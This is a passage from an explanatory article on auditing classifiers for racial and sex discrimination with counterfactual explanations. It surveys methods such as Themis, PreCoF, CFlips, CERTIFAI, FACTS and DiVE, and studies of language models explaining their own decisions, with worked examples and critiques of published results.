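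If applicants' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the lender with two thresholds has a causal discrimination score of 30 percent, because race decides for everyone between 5 and 8. Themis keeps sampling until its margin of error is small enough. After $r$ random inputs, of which a share $p$ changed output, the margin is

$$z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{r}}$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With $p=0.3$, about 320 random applicants are enough to estimate the score to within 5 percentage points.

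Comparing approval rates would also reveal this lender's discrimination, since it accepts 50 percent of white applicants and 20 percent of black ones. But Galhotra and colleagues point out that equal rates can hide discrimination. In their example, a bank lends to 30 percent of applicants from each of two races, choosing at random from one race and picking those with the most savings from the other. Many applicants would have got a different decision if they had belonged to the other race.

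Themis draws its inputs from the full range of values the software accepts, so some of them describe people who don't exist. A bank may care only about applicants who resemble its customers, and Themis can run on those instead. Galhotra and colleagues warn that limiting the inputs this way can conceal discrimination elsewhere in the input domain. They tested 20 systems, 12 of them from earlier work on avoiding discrimination, and found that software built with methods for removing discrimination sometimes still discriminated against as much as 98 percent of one part of the domain.

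The flip test is harder when nobody knows which attribute to suspect. Software with ten characteristics has 1,023 combinations to test. Themis avoids most of these tests because discrimination on one characteristic implies at least as much discrimination on every combination that includes it. This cut the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000 on average. A counterfactual search can change any feature that isn't frozen, so the auditor doesn't need to specify which attribute to test.

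### An exception for linear classifiers

In one situation, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does prove that the model doesn't use race. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) consider an auditor who sends inputs to a company and receives the model's output and an explanation for each. The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to a feature, which here means that at least one pair of inputs differs only in that feature and receives different outputs.

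Without explanations, the auditor can try random pairs. If a share $\epsilon$ of all pairs receive different outputs, the chance that $n$ random pairs all miss them is at most

$$(1-\epsilon)^n\le e^{-\epsilon n}$$

To keep the chance of missing the dependence below $\delta$, the auditor needs about $(1/\epsilon)\log(1/\delta)$ random pairs, where $\epsilon$ is the fraction of pairs whose outputs differ. If one pair in a hundred differs and the auditor accepts a 5 percent chance of missing the dependence, about 300 pairs are enough. Random testing can take more queries on real data. When Yadav and colleagues used it on decision trees trained to predict credit default, they needed an average of 905 queries on the deepest tree to find a pair whose outputs differed because of sex.

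With counterfactual explanations, the auditor needs only one query if the model is a linear classifier and the explanation is the nearest point in straight-line (L2) distance. A linear classifier has a flat decision boundary, $w\cdot x+b=0$, where $w$ lists the weights of the features. The shortest route from a point to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular direction is $w$ itself. If $x_0$ is the point where this route meets the boundary, then

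$$x-x_0=\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

The counterfactual point lies a tiny step beyond $x_0$ in the same direction, so every feature changes in proportion to its weight. If race stays the same, its weight is zero and the model ignores race for everyone. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation before squaring alters the proportions, but every feature with a nonzero weight still changes.

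This no longer holds for a distance function that adds absolute changes (L1). Take the boundary

$$2x_1+x_2=4$$

and start from the origin. Under L2, the nearest point on the boundary is (1.6, 0.8), so both features change, and the first changes twice as much because its weight is twice as large. Under L1, changing only $x_1$ gives (2, 0) at a distance of 2. Changing only $x_2$ gives (0, 4) at a distance of 4, and the L2 solution has an L1 distance of 2.4. The L1 explanation therefore changes only $x_1$. A classifier with the boundary $2x_1=4$, which ignores $x_2$ completely, would give exactly the same explanation. If $x_2$ were race, nobody could tell from the L1 explanation whether the model used it.

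The L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend keeps explanations short by leaving out features that the model may well use. In the law-school experiment, plain squared distance gave all five students impossible race values, but those values at least showed that the network used race.

The theorem applies only if features can take any numerical value. If race must be 0 or 1, the search can't move perpendicular to the decision boundary, and an unchanged race again proves nothing. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks. Where a network's boundary is smooth, an unchanged race at the nearest boundary point by L2 distance shows only that the output doesn't respond to tiny changes in race at that point.

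Even for a linear classifier, one explanation shows whether race has any weight, but not whether that weight affects many people. Yadav and colleagues prove that the share of pairs with different outputs is at most a constant times the weight. A model with a very small weight on race would therefore fail this audit even though it treats almost everyone the same regardless of race.

One query is enough to check that a counterfactual point is valid, but checking that it is the nearest can be computationally hard. Yadav and colleagues suggest sampling points closer to the original input and looking for one with a different output, though this may miss a nearer point. An auditor who concludes from an unchanged race that the model ignores race is therefore trusting the company's claim that the point is the nearest. The undo test relies only on truthful outputs from the model.

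## Comparing explanations between groups and finding proxies

The undo test and the flip test work only if race is one of the model's inputs. Companies often leave it out, and in fields such as lending the law may require them to. Without that input, even a perfect search cannot return an explanation that changes race. An auditor can't fix this by adding a race column, because the model would ignore it.

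An auditor with a separate record of each applicant's race can still compare the explanations that black and white applicants receive. Suppose a lender uses income and postcode. If a different postcode alone would have got 60 percent of rejected black applicants a loan, but only 10 percent of rejected white applicants, then rejected black applicants are more likely to have missed out on a loan because of their postcode. One applicant's explanation couldn't show this difference.

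A model that doesn't use race as an input treats two people with the same inputs identically, whatever their race. Any difference between the groups' explanations must therefore come from differences in their other features, such as where they live or how much they earn. Comparing groups can show which of these differences led to unfavourable decisions, but not whether the lender is entitled to use the feature.

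### The share of people one feature would rescue

Goethals and colleagues designed PreCoF (predictive counterfactual fairness) to look for both direct dependence and proxies. If the model receives the protected attribute, they run the flip test on everyone it rejected and count the people in each group whose decision changes. They can also change two protected attributes together, since a model might reject a black woman whom it would accept only if both her race and sex were different.

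To find proxies, they delete the protected attribute, train a new model and try changing one feature at a time for each rejected person. For a number, they try the values that divide the data into tenths. For a category, they try up to ten of the most common values. They then calculate, for each feature $j$ and group $g$,

$$\text{CoF}(j,g)=\frac{\text{rejected members of } g \text{ whom changing } j \text{ alone would rescue}}{\text{all rejected members of } g}$$

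A feature's PreCoF score is this share in the protected group minus the share in the other group. The feature with the highest score is the strongest candidate for a proxy. Goethals and colleagues also record people's current values and the values they would have to change to, which often makes a proxy easier to recognise.

Their worked example has five boys, five girls and a rule that predicts a fail for anyone who goes to School 2 or has a low IQ. The rule doesn't use sex. It predicts that two boys and one girl will pass, although two boys and three girls actually passed.

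| Pupils predicted to fail | School | IQ | Single change that gives a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One boy | 1 | Low | IQ |
| One boy | 2 | High | School |
| One boy | 2 | Low | None |
| Four girls | 2 | High | School |

Changing school would make the prediction favorable for all four girls and 1/3 of the boys, so school scores 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Changing IQ would do the same for none of the girls and 1/3 of the boys, so IQ scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. School is therefore the suspected proxy for gender.

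The data also includes pupils' hobbies, which identify their sex perfectly because only boys play basketball or football and only girls have dance or music as a hobby. Hobby still scores 0 because the rule doesn't use it. A search for features that correlate with sex would have picked hobby instead. So would an older measure by Kamiran and colleagues, which subtracts the part of the gap between two groups that a chosen feature can explain. In this example, boys' predicted pass rate is 1/5 higher than girls', and hobby "explains" the whole gap without affecting the predictions.

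PreCoF can miss a proxy when the protected group has several disadvantages at once. Suppose the four girls also had low IQs. Changing school alone would no longer change the decision for any of them, and the score for school would fall from 2/3 to −1/3, even though all four still went to the school that the rule penalises. Goethals and colleagues found this problem in COMPAS data on juveniles. Among defendants predicted to reoffend, those who weren't African-American were closer to the decision boundary, so a single change was more often enough to alter the prediction, and every feature was more common in their explanations. The researchers suggest extending the method to changes of two or more features.

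They tested every feature instead of using an existing search because a company that chooses the distance function, or which of many explanations to return, can hide bias. A complete search removes that choice. When they used NICE instead, they found the same general patterns but missed some cases of direct dependence. They also chose not to require counterfactual points to be plausible. In a hiring dataset where all the men are tall and all the women are short, a tall woman would count as implausible, so a search with that requirement could never reveal that height was keeping women out.

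### What PreCoF found in five datasets

The models in these experiments were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. PreCoF needs only a model's outputs, so it would also work on a neural network, but the findings might be different because two models trained on the same data can give very different results.

With race as an input, the forest predicted that 45 non-white people in the law-school data would fail the bar exam, but would have predicted that they would pass if they had been white. Three white people would have had the same change in prediction if they had been non-white. If the model only added a fixed amount for race, changing race could turn predicted fails into passes for only one of the two groups, so the forest must have combined race with other features.

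These counts depend on how many people in each group the model rejected. It predicted a fail for only 0.6 percent of white people, compared with 16.5 percent of non-white people, so few white people could have received such an explanation. In the Adult data on incomes, 13 women would have got the favourable prediction if they had been men, and one man would have got it if he had been a woman. About two thirds of the people in that dataset are men, and the forest rejected more men than women, so this explanation was roughly 20 times as common among rejected women as among rejected men.

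Goethals and colleagues then trained each model without the protected attribute, and again without the feature with the highest PreCoF score. The table shows the gap in favourable predictions between the two groups each time.

| Data | Groups | Gap with attribute | Gap without it | Top PreCoF feature | Gap without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, women | 0.170 | 0.171 | Marital status | 0.168 |
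| Catalan juvenile offenders | Locals, foreigners | 0.175 | 0.119 | National group | 0.010 |
| Crime by community | Non-black, black | 0.045 | 0.035 | Births to unmarried parents | 0.035 |
| Student grades | Boys, girls | 0.043 | 0.115 | School | 0.066 |
| Law school | White, non-white | 0.159 | 0.143 | LSAT | 0.075 |

The student data shows why deleting a protected attribute can backfire. With sex as an input, the model would have predicted above-average scores for three boys if they had been girls, and no girl would have benefited from being a boy. Direct dependence on sex therefore disadvantaged boys, while the school feature disadvantaged girls, who more often went to the school with lower average grades. The published averages imply that about 38 percent of girls went there, compared with 30 percent of boys.

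Within each school, girls scored about one point higher than boys. A model that has sex as an input can account for this difference, which partly offsets the effect of the school. A model without that input bases its prediction for a girl on a school average that includes the boys' lower grades. Removing sex from the inputs widened the gap between boys' and girls' rates of favourable predictions from 0.043 to 0.115. All three models gave girls favourable predictions less often than boys, even though girls had better grades overall.

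In the Adult data, women's explanations more often changed their marital status to married or their relationship to "husband". Only men had the value "husband", so it revealed a person's sex. Deleting sex and marital status barely reduced the gap, probably because the relationship column remained.

National group was an equally obvious proxy for being foreign, and deleting it almost closed the gap among the juvenile offenders. (The middle figure for that dataset is doubtful, because the published rates of 81.2 and 75.2 percent differ by 0.060, not 0.119.) For the crime data, the forest gave every non-black community the favourable prediction, so PreCoF had no explanations from that group to compare. The feature in the table is therefore only the most common one in the explanations for black communities.

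The law-school result is harder to interpret because a law school has obvious reasons to consider an admission test. The LSAT was the only feature that appeared more often in non-white people's explanations, and deleting it halved the gap while lowering accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Goethals and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide whether such a feature is justified, and note that the answer can depend on the setting. For example, height may be relevant when hiring a firefighter, but it would only be a proxy for sex when hiring a chief executive.

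### Matching people across groups

FlipTest, a method by Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, compares people instead of features. As Goethals and colleagues describe it, the method uses an optimal transport map, which pairs each woman with a man so that the total distance between paired people is as small as possible. The auditor runs the model on both members of each pair and examines the pairs with different outputs. Changing only the sex column wouldn't be enough, because men's and women's records usually also differ in features that correlate with sex.

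Suppose three women earn 30,000, 40,000 and 50,000, and three men earn 35,000, 48,000 and 60,000. Pairing them in order of income minimizes the total income difference within pairs. If a lender approves anyone who earns at least 45,000, it makes different decisions only for the middle pair, rejecting the woman and accepting the man. The lender's rule doesn't use sex, but it approves fewer women than men because the women earn less.

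FlipTest's pairs depend on the distance function, so it has some of the same difficulties as a counterfactual search. PreCoF avoids these difficulties because it does not measure distance. But FlipTest can compare people who differ in several features at once, including those who would not get a favorable prediction if only one feature changed.

### Guessing the group of the counterfactual point

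Counterfactual Flips uses a second model to predict which group a counterfactual belongs to. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) illustrate it with the example of Anna, whose bank doesn't record her sex and refuses her a loan. A search changes her income, her regular transactions and the length of her employment contract until the bank's model approves her. A classifier trained to predict sex from the same features labels her original record female and the approved version male. Cornacchia and colleagues take this as a sign that the bank's model favours men.

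For each rejected person $x$, they generate 100 counterfactual points $c_1,\dots,c_k$ with DiCE and calculate the share that the second classifier $f_s$ assigns to the other group:

$$\text{CFlips}(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[f_s(c_i)\neq f_s(x)\big]$$

They average this within each group and compare the results. If approval has nothing to do with sex, women's points should change to male about as often as men's change to female. A companion paper, *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), gives the rates for each group. None of the models received sex or race as an input when making predictions.

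| Model and data | Privileged group | Other group | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees), Adult | Men 9.1% | Women 79.5% | 70.4 |
| Neural network, Adult | Men 9.1% | Women 80.5% | 71.4 |
| Adversarial debiasing, Adult | Men 35.0% | Women 43.0% | 8.1 |
| Neural network, crime data | White 6.1% | Other races 82.5% | 76.4 |

Adversarial debiasing penalises a model during training if a second model can infer people's sex from the first model's predictions. It reduced the gap from about 70 points to 8.

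To find the proxies responsible, Cornacchia and colleagues calculate how strongly the change in each feature correlates with the change in the second classifier's estimated probability that the person belongs to the privileged group. A strongly correlated feature tends to change when a woman's record starts to look like a man's.

### Whether a legitimate feature raises the score

A high score isn't strong evidence of unfairness, because legitimate features can also produce one. Suppose a lender decides based only on hours worked and approves anyone who works at least 45 a week. Men in the data tend to work longer hours, so the second classifier labels anyone who works at least 42 as male. A woman who works 38 hours would need 45 to be approved, and at 45 the classifier would label her male. A man who works 43 hours would also need 45, but his label would stay the same. Men who work 38 hours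 aren't counted, because the method leaves out anyone whose original group the classifier gets wrong. The label therefore flips for every woman counted and for none of the men, which gives a gap of 100 points, the largest possible, even though the lender applies the same rule to everyone.

The Adult data would give a large gap even for a model that made no mistakes. From the proportions that Cornacchia and colleagues report, about 31 percent of men and 11 percent of women earn over $50,000, so about 85 percent of these high earners are men. If a search picked its counterfactual points at random from the real high earners, and the second classifier were always right, women would flip 85 percent of the time and men 15 percent. That gap of 70 points is about as large as the gaps reported for ordinary models. The comparison is rough because real searches prefer nearby points, but much of the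 reported gap may reflect the difference in earnings in the data rather than how the model treats men and women.

An experiment with a reduced version of the Adult data supports the same conclusion. Cornacchia and colleagues removed sex, age, race and marital status, along with every feature that correlated noticeably with any of them. That left education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. The gap fell from 74 to 18 points for a support-vector machine and from 67 to 40 for logistic regression, but it hardly changed for XGBoost and rose from 71 to 92 for the neural network. Weekly hours were among the features that increased when a record flipped to male. So features that many people would consider relevant to income can produce a very large gap, and an auditor still has to decide which of them are acceptable.

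The choice of second classifier also matters. On the reduced data, the support-vector machine's gap was 18 points when XGBoost predicted people's sex, 67 with a random forest and 86 with a neural network. All three classifiers were right about 75 percent of the time, not much better than the 68 percent they would have got by always guessing "male". On the full Adult data, where they were right about 85 percent of the time, their results for the support-vector machine differed by less than a point. On a small German credit dataset, the neural network labelled everyone male, so no one could flip.

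The number of counterfactual points can also change the conclusion. For one debiased linear model in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*, the gap was 0.3 points with 10 counterfactual points per person and 32.5 with 100. Larger sets include points farther from the original record, which are more likely to resemble a different person. Cornacchia and colleagues therefore propose a second score that ranks the points from closest to farthest and gives the point at rank $p$ a weight of $1/\log_2(p+1)$. The weight is 1 for the closest point, 0.5 for the third and about 0.15 for the hundredth. For XGBoost on the Adult data, the score was about 0.90 for men and 0.23 for women, where 1 would mean that no point flipped.

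### Comparing how far people have to go

An auditor can compare applicants' distances to their nearest counterfactual points instead of comparing the features in their explanations. If these distances are much larger for black applicants than for white applicants, black applicants need larger changes to get a loan. *CERTIFAI* (Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh, 2019) uses this idea to check a model's treatment of both individuals and groups.

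The search is a genetic algorithm that needs only the model's outputs. It starts with random points that receive the desired output and keeps the ones nearest to the original person. It then changes some of their values at random, swaps values between points, discards any point that no longer receives the desired output, and repeats.

For an individual, Sharma and colleagues run the search twice, once with race frozen and once with race free to change. They report fitness, which is 1 divided by the distance to the best point. For one person in the Adult data, fitness rose from 0.63 to 0.87 when race could change, so the distance fell from about 1.59 to 1.15. For another, fitness rose from 0.41 to 0.62 when sex could change. A third person's fitness was 0.81 whether or not race could change. Sharma and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model had been fair to that person.

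With an exact search, a rise in fitness when race is allowed to change would prove direct dependence on race under their distance function. But a genetic algorithm relies on chance, so the run with race frozen may have found a worse counterfactual by chance. Equal fitness is even weaker evidence, for the same reason that an unchanged race in an explanation is weak evidence.

The test of individuals needs race as an input, but the comparison of groups doesn't. Sharma and colleagues define the burden on a group $g$ as the average distance from its members to their nearest counterfactual points:

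$$\text{Burden}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\in g}\big[d(x,c^*)\big]$$

In the Adult data, they found a higher burden on black people and on those whose race was recorded as "other" than on the remaining groups. A later survey, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), describes burden as the average distance between the counterfactuals of people in the same group, which would be a different measure. If everyone in a group started from the same point and needed the same large change, their counterfactuals would coincide, so the survey's measure would be zero even though the burden would be high.

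Sharma and colleagues also suggest comparing average fitness, but this can give the opposite result from burden. Suppose one group has two members at distances 1 and 9, and another has two members who are both at distance 4. The first group has the higher burden, 5 against 4, but also the higher average fitness, 0.56 against 0.25, which would mean its members reach a favourable outcome more easily.

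Burden has a more serious flaw when it covers only rejected people, as in the *CERTIFAI* experiment. Suppose there are ten men and ten women, and in each group one person scores 1 and nine score 5.5. A lender accepts men who score at least 5 and women who score at least 6. It rejects one man, who needs 4 more points, so the burden on men is 4. It rejects all ten women. One needs 5 more points and nine need half a point, so the burden on women is 0.95. The burden on women is much lower because the lender rejected so many women who had nearly qualified. Counting accepted people as having a distance of zero would reverse the result, giving a burden of 0.4 for men and 0.95 for women.

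### Audits of subgroups

A single outlier can also distort an average. *Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes ten employees whom a model has passed over for promotion, five from each of two races. The burden is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, but the second group's is higher only because one employee would need an effort of 6 to get promoted. The other four could do it with an effort of 2 or less, compared with three of the five in the first group. If nobody can realistically manage more than 2, the first group is worse off.

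FACTS compares the share of each group that could reach the favourable outcome with changes up to a given size, and repeats the comparison across all sizes. It also offers measures that don't depend on the size of a change. In one, the auditor takes a list of changes, such as moving to a managerial job or working overtime, applies each one to everyone in a subgroup, and compares the shares of men and women who would then get the favourable outcome. Another counts the changes that would each give at least a chosen share of a group that outcome. Because every member of the subgroup makes the same change, an error in measuring its size affects men and women equally.

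Kavouras and colleagues used FACTS to examine a logistic regression trained on the Adult data. Among people aged 41 to 50 who worked in sales, changing to an executive or managerial job would have given about 40 percent of the rejected men a favourable prediction. None of the listed changes would have done so for as many as 30 percent of the women. A comparison of all men with all women could easily miss a difference confined to one age group and occupation.

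Some of the subgroups at the top of the rankings are less convincing. One consisted of white people aged 41 to 50 who had never married and didn't live with family. Becoming married would have reversed the rejection for 70.5 percent of the women, while no change reached the required 70 percent for men. FACTS gave this an infinite unfairness score, although the best results for the two sexes were only 11 percentage points apart. The subgroup covered little more than 1 percent of rejected men and women. An auditor who ranks thousands of such small groups will find some gaps that arose by chance, and a sharp threshold can make a modest gap look extreme.

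Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), in *FGCE*, look for a small set of counterfactual points that a whole group can share. They build a graph of records, connecting two if a person could feasibly change from one to the other in a small step. A person can use a counterfactual point only if a chain of these steps leads to it. The method then finds the fewest points that can serve everyone in the group, and the longest distance anyone in it would have to go.

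In the Adult data, women needed five shared points and a maximum distance of 0.7, while men needed twelve points and 1.2. This makes men look worse off, whereas PreCoF found that the forest made favourable predictions for women much less often. The two audits examined different people. Fragkathoulas and colleagues included only people with high incomes whom the model had predicted to have low ones, which excluded most low-paid women. They also left out anyone who had no feasible route to a better prediction.

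The larger number of men also explains part of the difference, since a larger group is more likely to contain someone who is hard to reach, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. With a maximum distance of 0.4 and up to ten counterfactual points, the method could cover 80 percent of the women but only 36 percent of the men. The audits' results differ even for marital status, which had the highest PreCoF score for women but changed only in men's counterfactual points in this experiment. An auditor who reports that a feature or a model works against women should therefore also report which women the audit included.

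### Making the explanations equal

Some researchers want explanations themselves to be fair. *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lender that rejects two applicants with similar finances. One learns that a salary increase of 10,000 would be enough, while the other learns only that she should find a co-signer and improve her credit score. Both explanations may be correct, but the first is more useful. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* also reports that Artelt and Hammer found counterfactuals to be less robust for minority groups, meaning that a slight mistake in a person's record was more likely to make the advice wrong.

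Ezzeddine and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a program that searches for counterfactual explanations. The program tries changes and receives rewards for those that are valid, small and plausible, as usual. It also receives rewards for giving similar people similar explanations, and for giving different groups the same chance of a favourable outcome and a similar number of ways to reach it. The training does not change the model that makes the decisions.

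This could help applicants, but it would interfere with an audit. In the earlier example, the lender's use of postcodes makes black applicants lose more loans than white applicants. A search that aims for equal explanations could return the same advice for rejected applicants of both races, to earn 5,000 more, as long as that was enough for both. Their explanations would then match, even though changing only the postcode would still get 60 percent of the black applicants and 10 percent of the white ones approved. To find this difference, an auditor would have to query the model directly with different postcodes, as PreCoF does, instead of comparing the explanations that the lender sends out.

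## Images and text, where race and sex are not separate inputs

The flip test and the undo test change a column in a table and run the model again, but a photograph has no column for race or sex. A neural network receives a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels as 49,152 numbers, and a person's apparent sex can be seen only in the pattern that thousands of them form together. A search that changes each pixel separately tends to find an adversarial example, which does not show whether the network depends on sex.

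Text has a milder version of the problem. A résumé can reveal sex through a first name, a "Mrs", a pronoun and the name of a women's society. A search that replaces "Emily" with "Ryan" but leaves "she/her" in place produces a résumé few real applicants would send, so the model's response to it shows little about how the model treats men. A gradient search also can't move from one name to another in small steps.

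### Searching through realistic faces

With images, researchers get around this by searching through the settings of a program that draws faces. Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, trained a variational autoencoder on photographs. Its encoder compresses a face into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns such a list back into a face. The search changes the code $z$ instead of the pixels, and minimises

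$$\ell\big(f(G(z)),\,y'\big)+\lambda\,c\big(x,G(z)\big)$$

As in the 2017 objective, one term ($\ell$) measures the gap between the classifier's output and the desired one, and the other ($c$) measures the distance from the original. Here, however, the decoder ($G$) generates every candidate face. The search encodes the photograph, then repeatedly takes a small gradient step in the code, decodes the result and runs the classifier on it until the output changes. One step in the code can alter thousands of pixels together, for example by widening a smile, so the result still looks like a face.

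*Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues, 2021) used the same idea in a method called DiVE, which was designed to avoid trivial explanations. For example, the easiest way to change a smile detector's prediction is to add or remove a smile, which is correct but useless to anyone looking for bias. One version of DiVE therefore sorts the numbers in the code into groups that influence the classifier together, and changes only one group for each explanation. Most explanations then have to change the prediction in some other way. For a classifier that predicted whether a face looked young, 51 percent of DiVE's explanations were non-trivial, compared with 5 percent for an older method called Progressive Exaggeration.

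### The smile test

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether such explanations can reveal a dependence on sex by training a smile classifier to have that dependence. They used CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities. In the classifier's training data, the men were smiling and the women were not. They trained a second smile classifier on data without this link. They then used a search to generate faces that changed each classifier's prediction, and a separate classifier to check whether the person's apparent sex had changed too. The separate classifier had labelled sex perfectly on real photographs.

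| Classifier and direction of change | DiVE | Progressive Exaggeration | xGEM+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, to smiling | 22% | 12% | 29% |
| Biased, to not smiling | 36% | 35% | 33% |
| Unbiased, to smiling | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| Unbiased, to not smiling | 7% | 8% | 15% |

The figures are the shares of explanations in which apparent sex changed. All three methods changed it more often for the biased classifier. (xGEM+ is an earlier method of Joshi's, rebuilt with DiVE's autoencoder.)

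Rodríguez and colleagues compare these rates with what they call the ground truth, which is the gap between the classifier's accuracy on men and on women. The gaps are 75 and 67 percent for the biased classifier and 4 and 0 percent for the other. They confirm that the first classifier had learned to rely on sex, but they don't alone determine how often a perfect search should change the person's sex. That rate also depends on how far apart male and female faces lie in the latent code. This distance acts like the penalty for changing a category in a table, but it results from the autoencoder's training instead of being chosen by someone.

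Another published figure is hard to reconcile with the table. When the target was "smiling" and the classifier was biased, 89 percent of DiVE's faces looked male. If only 22 percent had changed sex, at least 67 percent must have looked male to begin with. But a classifier that links smiling to men should have classified mostly women as unsmiling. The contrast between the two classifiers is probably sound, but the rates may not measure exactly what they are described as measuring.

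### The hair-colour test

Joshi and colleagues had run a similar test two years earlier with two classifiers that distinguished black hair from blond. They trained one on photographs in which everyone with black hair was male and everyone with blond hair was female, and the other on CelebA's standard training photographs. When the search changed a person's hair colour, it also changed their apparent sex in 43 percent of cases for the first classifier and 17 percent for the second.

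The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of the two classifiers. The main text is more likely to be right, because the classifier with the 43 percent rate was also less accurate (92 percent against 99), as we'd expect if it had learned a false link between hair and sex. In the standard photographs, too, most blond people are women, so the second classifier may have learned a weaker form of the same link, and part of its 17 percent rate could be real dependence on sex.

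### Where the change of sex comes from

The main difficulty with both tests is that something besides the classifier could have changed a person's apparent sex. If most of the smiling people in an autoencoder's training photographs are women, the autoencoder may be unable to add a smile without making the face more feminine. The search will then change apparent sex even if the classifier's prediction doesn't depend on it. A plausibility constraint can change race along with postcode for the same reason. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that a generator trained on biased data could produce biased counterfactuals. In the hair-colour test, the generator was trained on the same skewed photographs as the second classifier.

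The judge can also be wrong. If it treats blond hair as a sign that someone is a woman, changing the hair colour is enough to change its output. Joshi and colleagues adjusted their judge so that its error rates were the same for both hair colours, but a judge that works on photographs may still fail on generated faces. Rodríguez and colleagues asked 20 people whether generated faces showed the attribute that a classifier was meant to detect. Their answers correlated only weakly with the judge's output, between 0.17 and 0.37 depending on the method. That experiment covered many attributes, so the agreement on sex alone may have been better.

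The second classifier in each test removes much of this problem, because the generator and the judge are the same for both. If apparent sex changes in 36 percent of explanations for one classifier and 7 percent for the other, the difference must come largely from the classifiers. But an auditor who examines a company's classifier usually has no unbiased version to compare it with, and a rate of 10 or 20 percent is hard to interpret alone. The undo test doesn't help much either, because an image has no column for sex that the auditor could restore. The auditor would have to use the generator to put the same smile on a face of the original sex, and the generator might alter the smile too.

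The 2019 and 2021 results are now mainly of historical interest because the generators have changed. *MaskDiME* (2026) and *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) both use diffusion models. Diffusion models can also add changes that a classifier doesn't require, as the diffusion method for loan data did, so an auditor would still need a comparison classifier.

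Some current models read images and text together, so an auditor can run a simpler test by leaving the image unchanged and stating the patient's race in words. *MedQA-MM* (2026) describes a 52-year-old woman with breathlessness, weight loss and a dry cough. Adding a description of her race or ethnicity changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis. The paper presents only cases in which an automated judge found a strong effect, so this example shows that such a change can happen but not how often.

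### Explanations that language models give of their own decisions

A language model can write a counterfactual explanation itself, without a search, a generator or a judge. If it predicts that a patient has heart disease, a doctor can ask what would have changed the prediction, and the model might answer that a blood pressure of 110 would have. But this answer is a guess about what the model would predict for a patient with that blood pressure, and the only way to check it is to give the model the changed details in a new conversation.

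Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, made this check with seven models, including o3, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They chose tasks with few enough possible inputs to test them all. In one, the model predicted from a person's age and education whether they earned more than $50,000. The researchers obtained its prediction for all 1,920 possible combinations, so they knew the smallest change that would alter a prediction. The other tasks were to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million and whether a patient had heart disease.

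When the researchers asked only for a counterfactual, the models nearly always gave a valid one. On the income task, 97 percent of the stated changes altered the prediction, and o3 reached 100 percent on all three tasks. But the changes were much larger than necessary. On average, o3 overshot the nearest valid point by 16 percent of the full range of the data on the income task, 42 percent on house prices and 50 percent on heart disease. When asked what would make a house cost more than $1.5 million, it described the largest house in the data 46 percent of the time. Across all models and tasks, only about 3 percent of explanations gave the smallest valid change.

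When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models erred in the opposite direction, usually making changes too small to alter the prediction. Validity on the income task fell from 97 to 36 percent. The share of changes that were the smallest possible rose, but only to 15 percent.

Arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, at least for the stronger models. In a separate test, o3 picked the nearest of four points in all 1,000 trials. Mayne and colleagues also read 30 of the reasoning texts a DeepSeek-R1 model wrote before answering. The model compared distances correctly, but it treated the prediction as some other model's and never tried to work out what its own answer would be. Telling it to do so raised validity on house prices only from 21 to 23 percent.

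These errors matter for an audit because an explanation that changes too much can include sex even when sex didn't affect the prediction. In the heart-disease task, where sex was an input, o3 moved to the highest or lowest point in the data in 34 percent of its explanations. That move can change the patient's sex.

A model can also wrongly indicate that changing only a person's sex would change its answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) asked six models to make the smallest realistic change to a medical exam question that would make a different answer correct. In a question about a 24-year-old man with a bowel disease, GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman, then gave the same answer as before. Only 25 percent of the study's 900 attempts passed, though attempts also failed if automated judges rated the change implausible or too broad.

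On some tasks, larger models are better at editing a text to change their own prediction. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten Llama and Qwen models on judging whether film reviews were positive and whether one sentence followed from another. The models' edits changed their predictions in 3 to 96 percent of cases, and each doubling of a model's size added about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its results. The tasks may explain the difference, because replacing "dull" with "engaging" will make most negative film reviews positive, but no single word marks the age at which a model starts to predict a high income.

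Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close the edits were to the original text rather than searching for the smallest possible edit, which would be very hard to find in ordinary language. When they asked the models to list the decisive words before editing, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the words that people had marked as important, but they didn't consistently change more predictions. So an explanation can look more sensible without describing the model any better.

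### Swapping names and other cues

An auditor can apply the flip test to text by using two versions of an application that differ only in their cues to race or sex. The test doesn't depend on any explanations the model generates of its own predictions.

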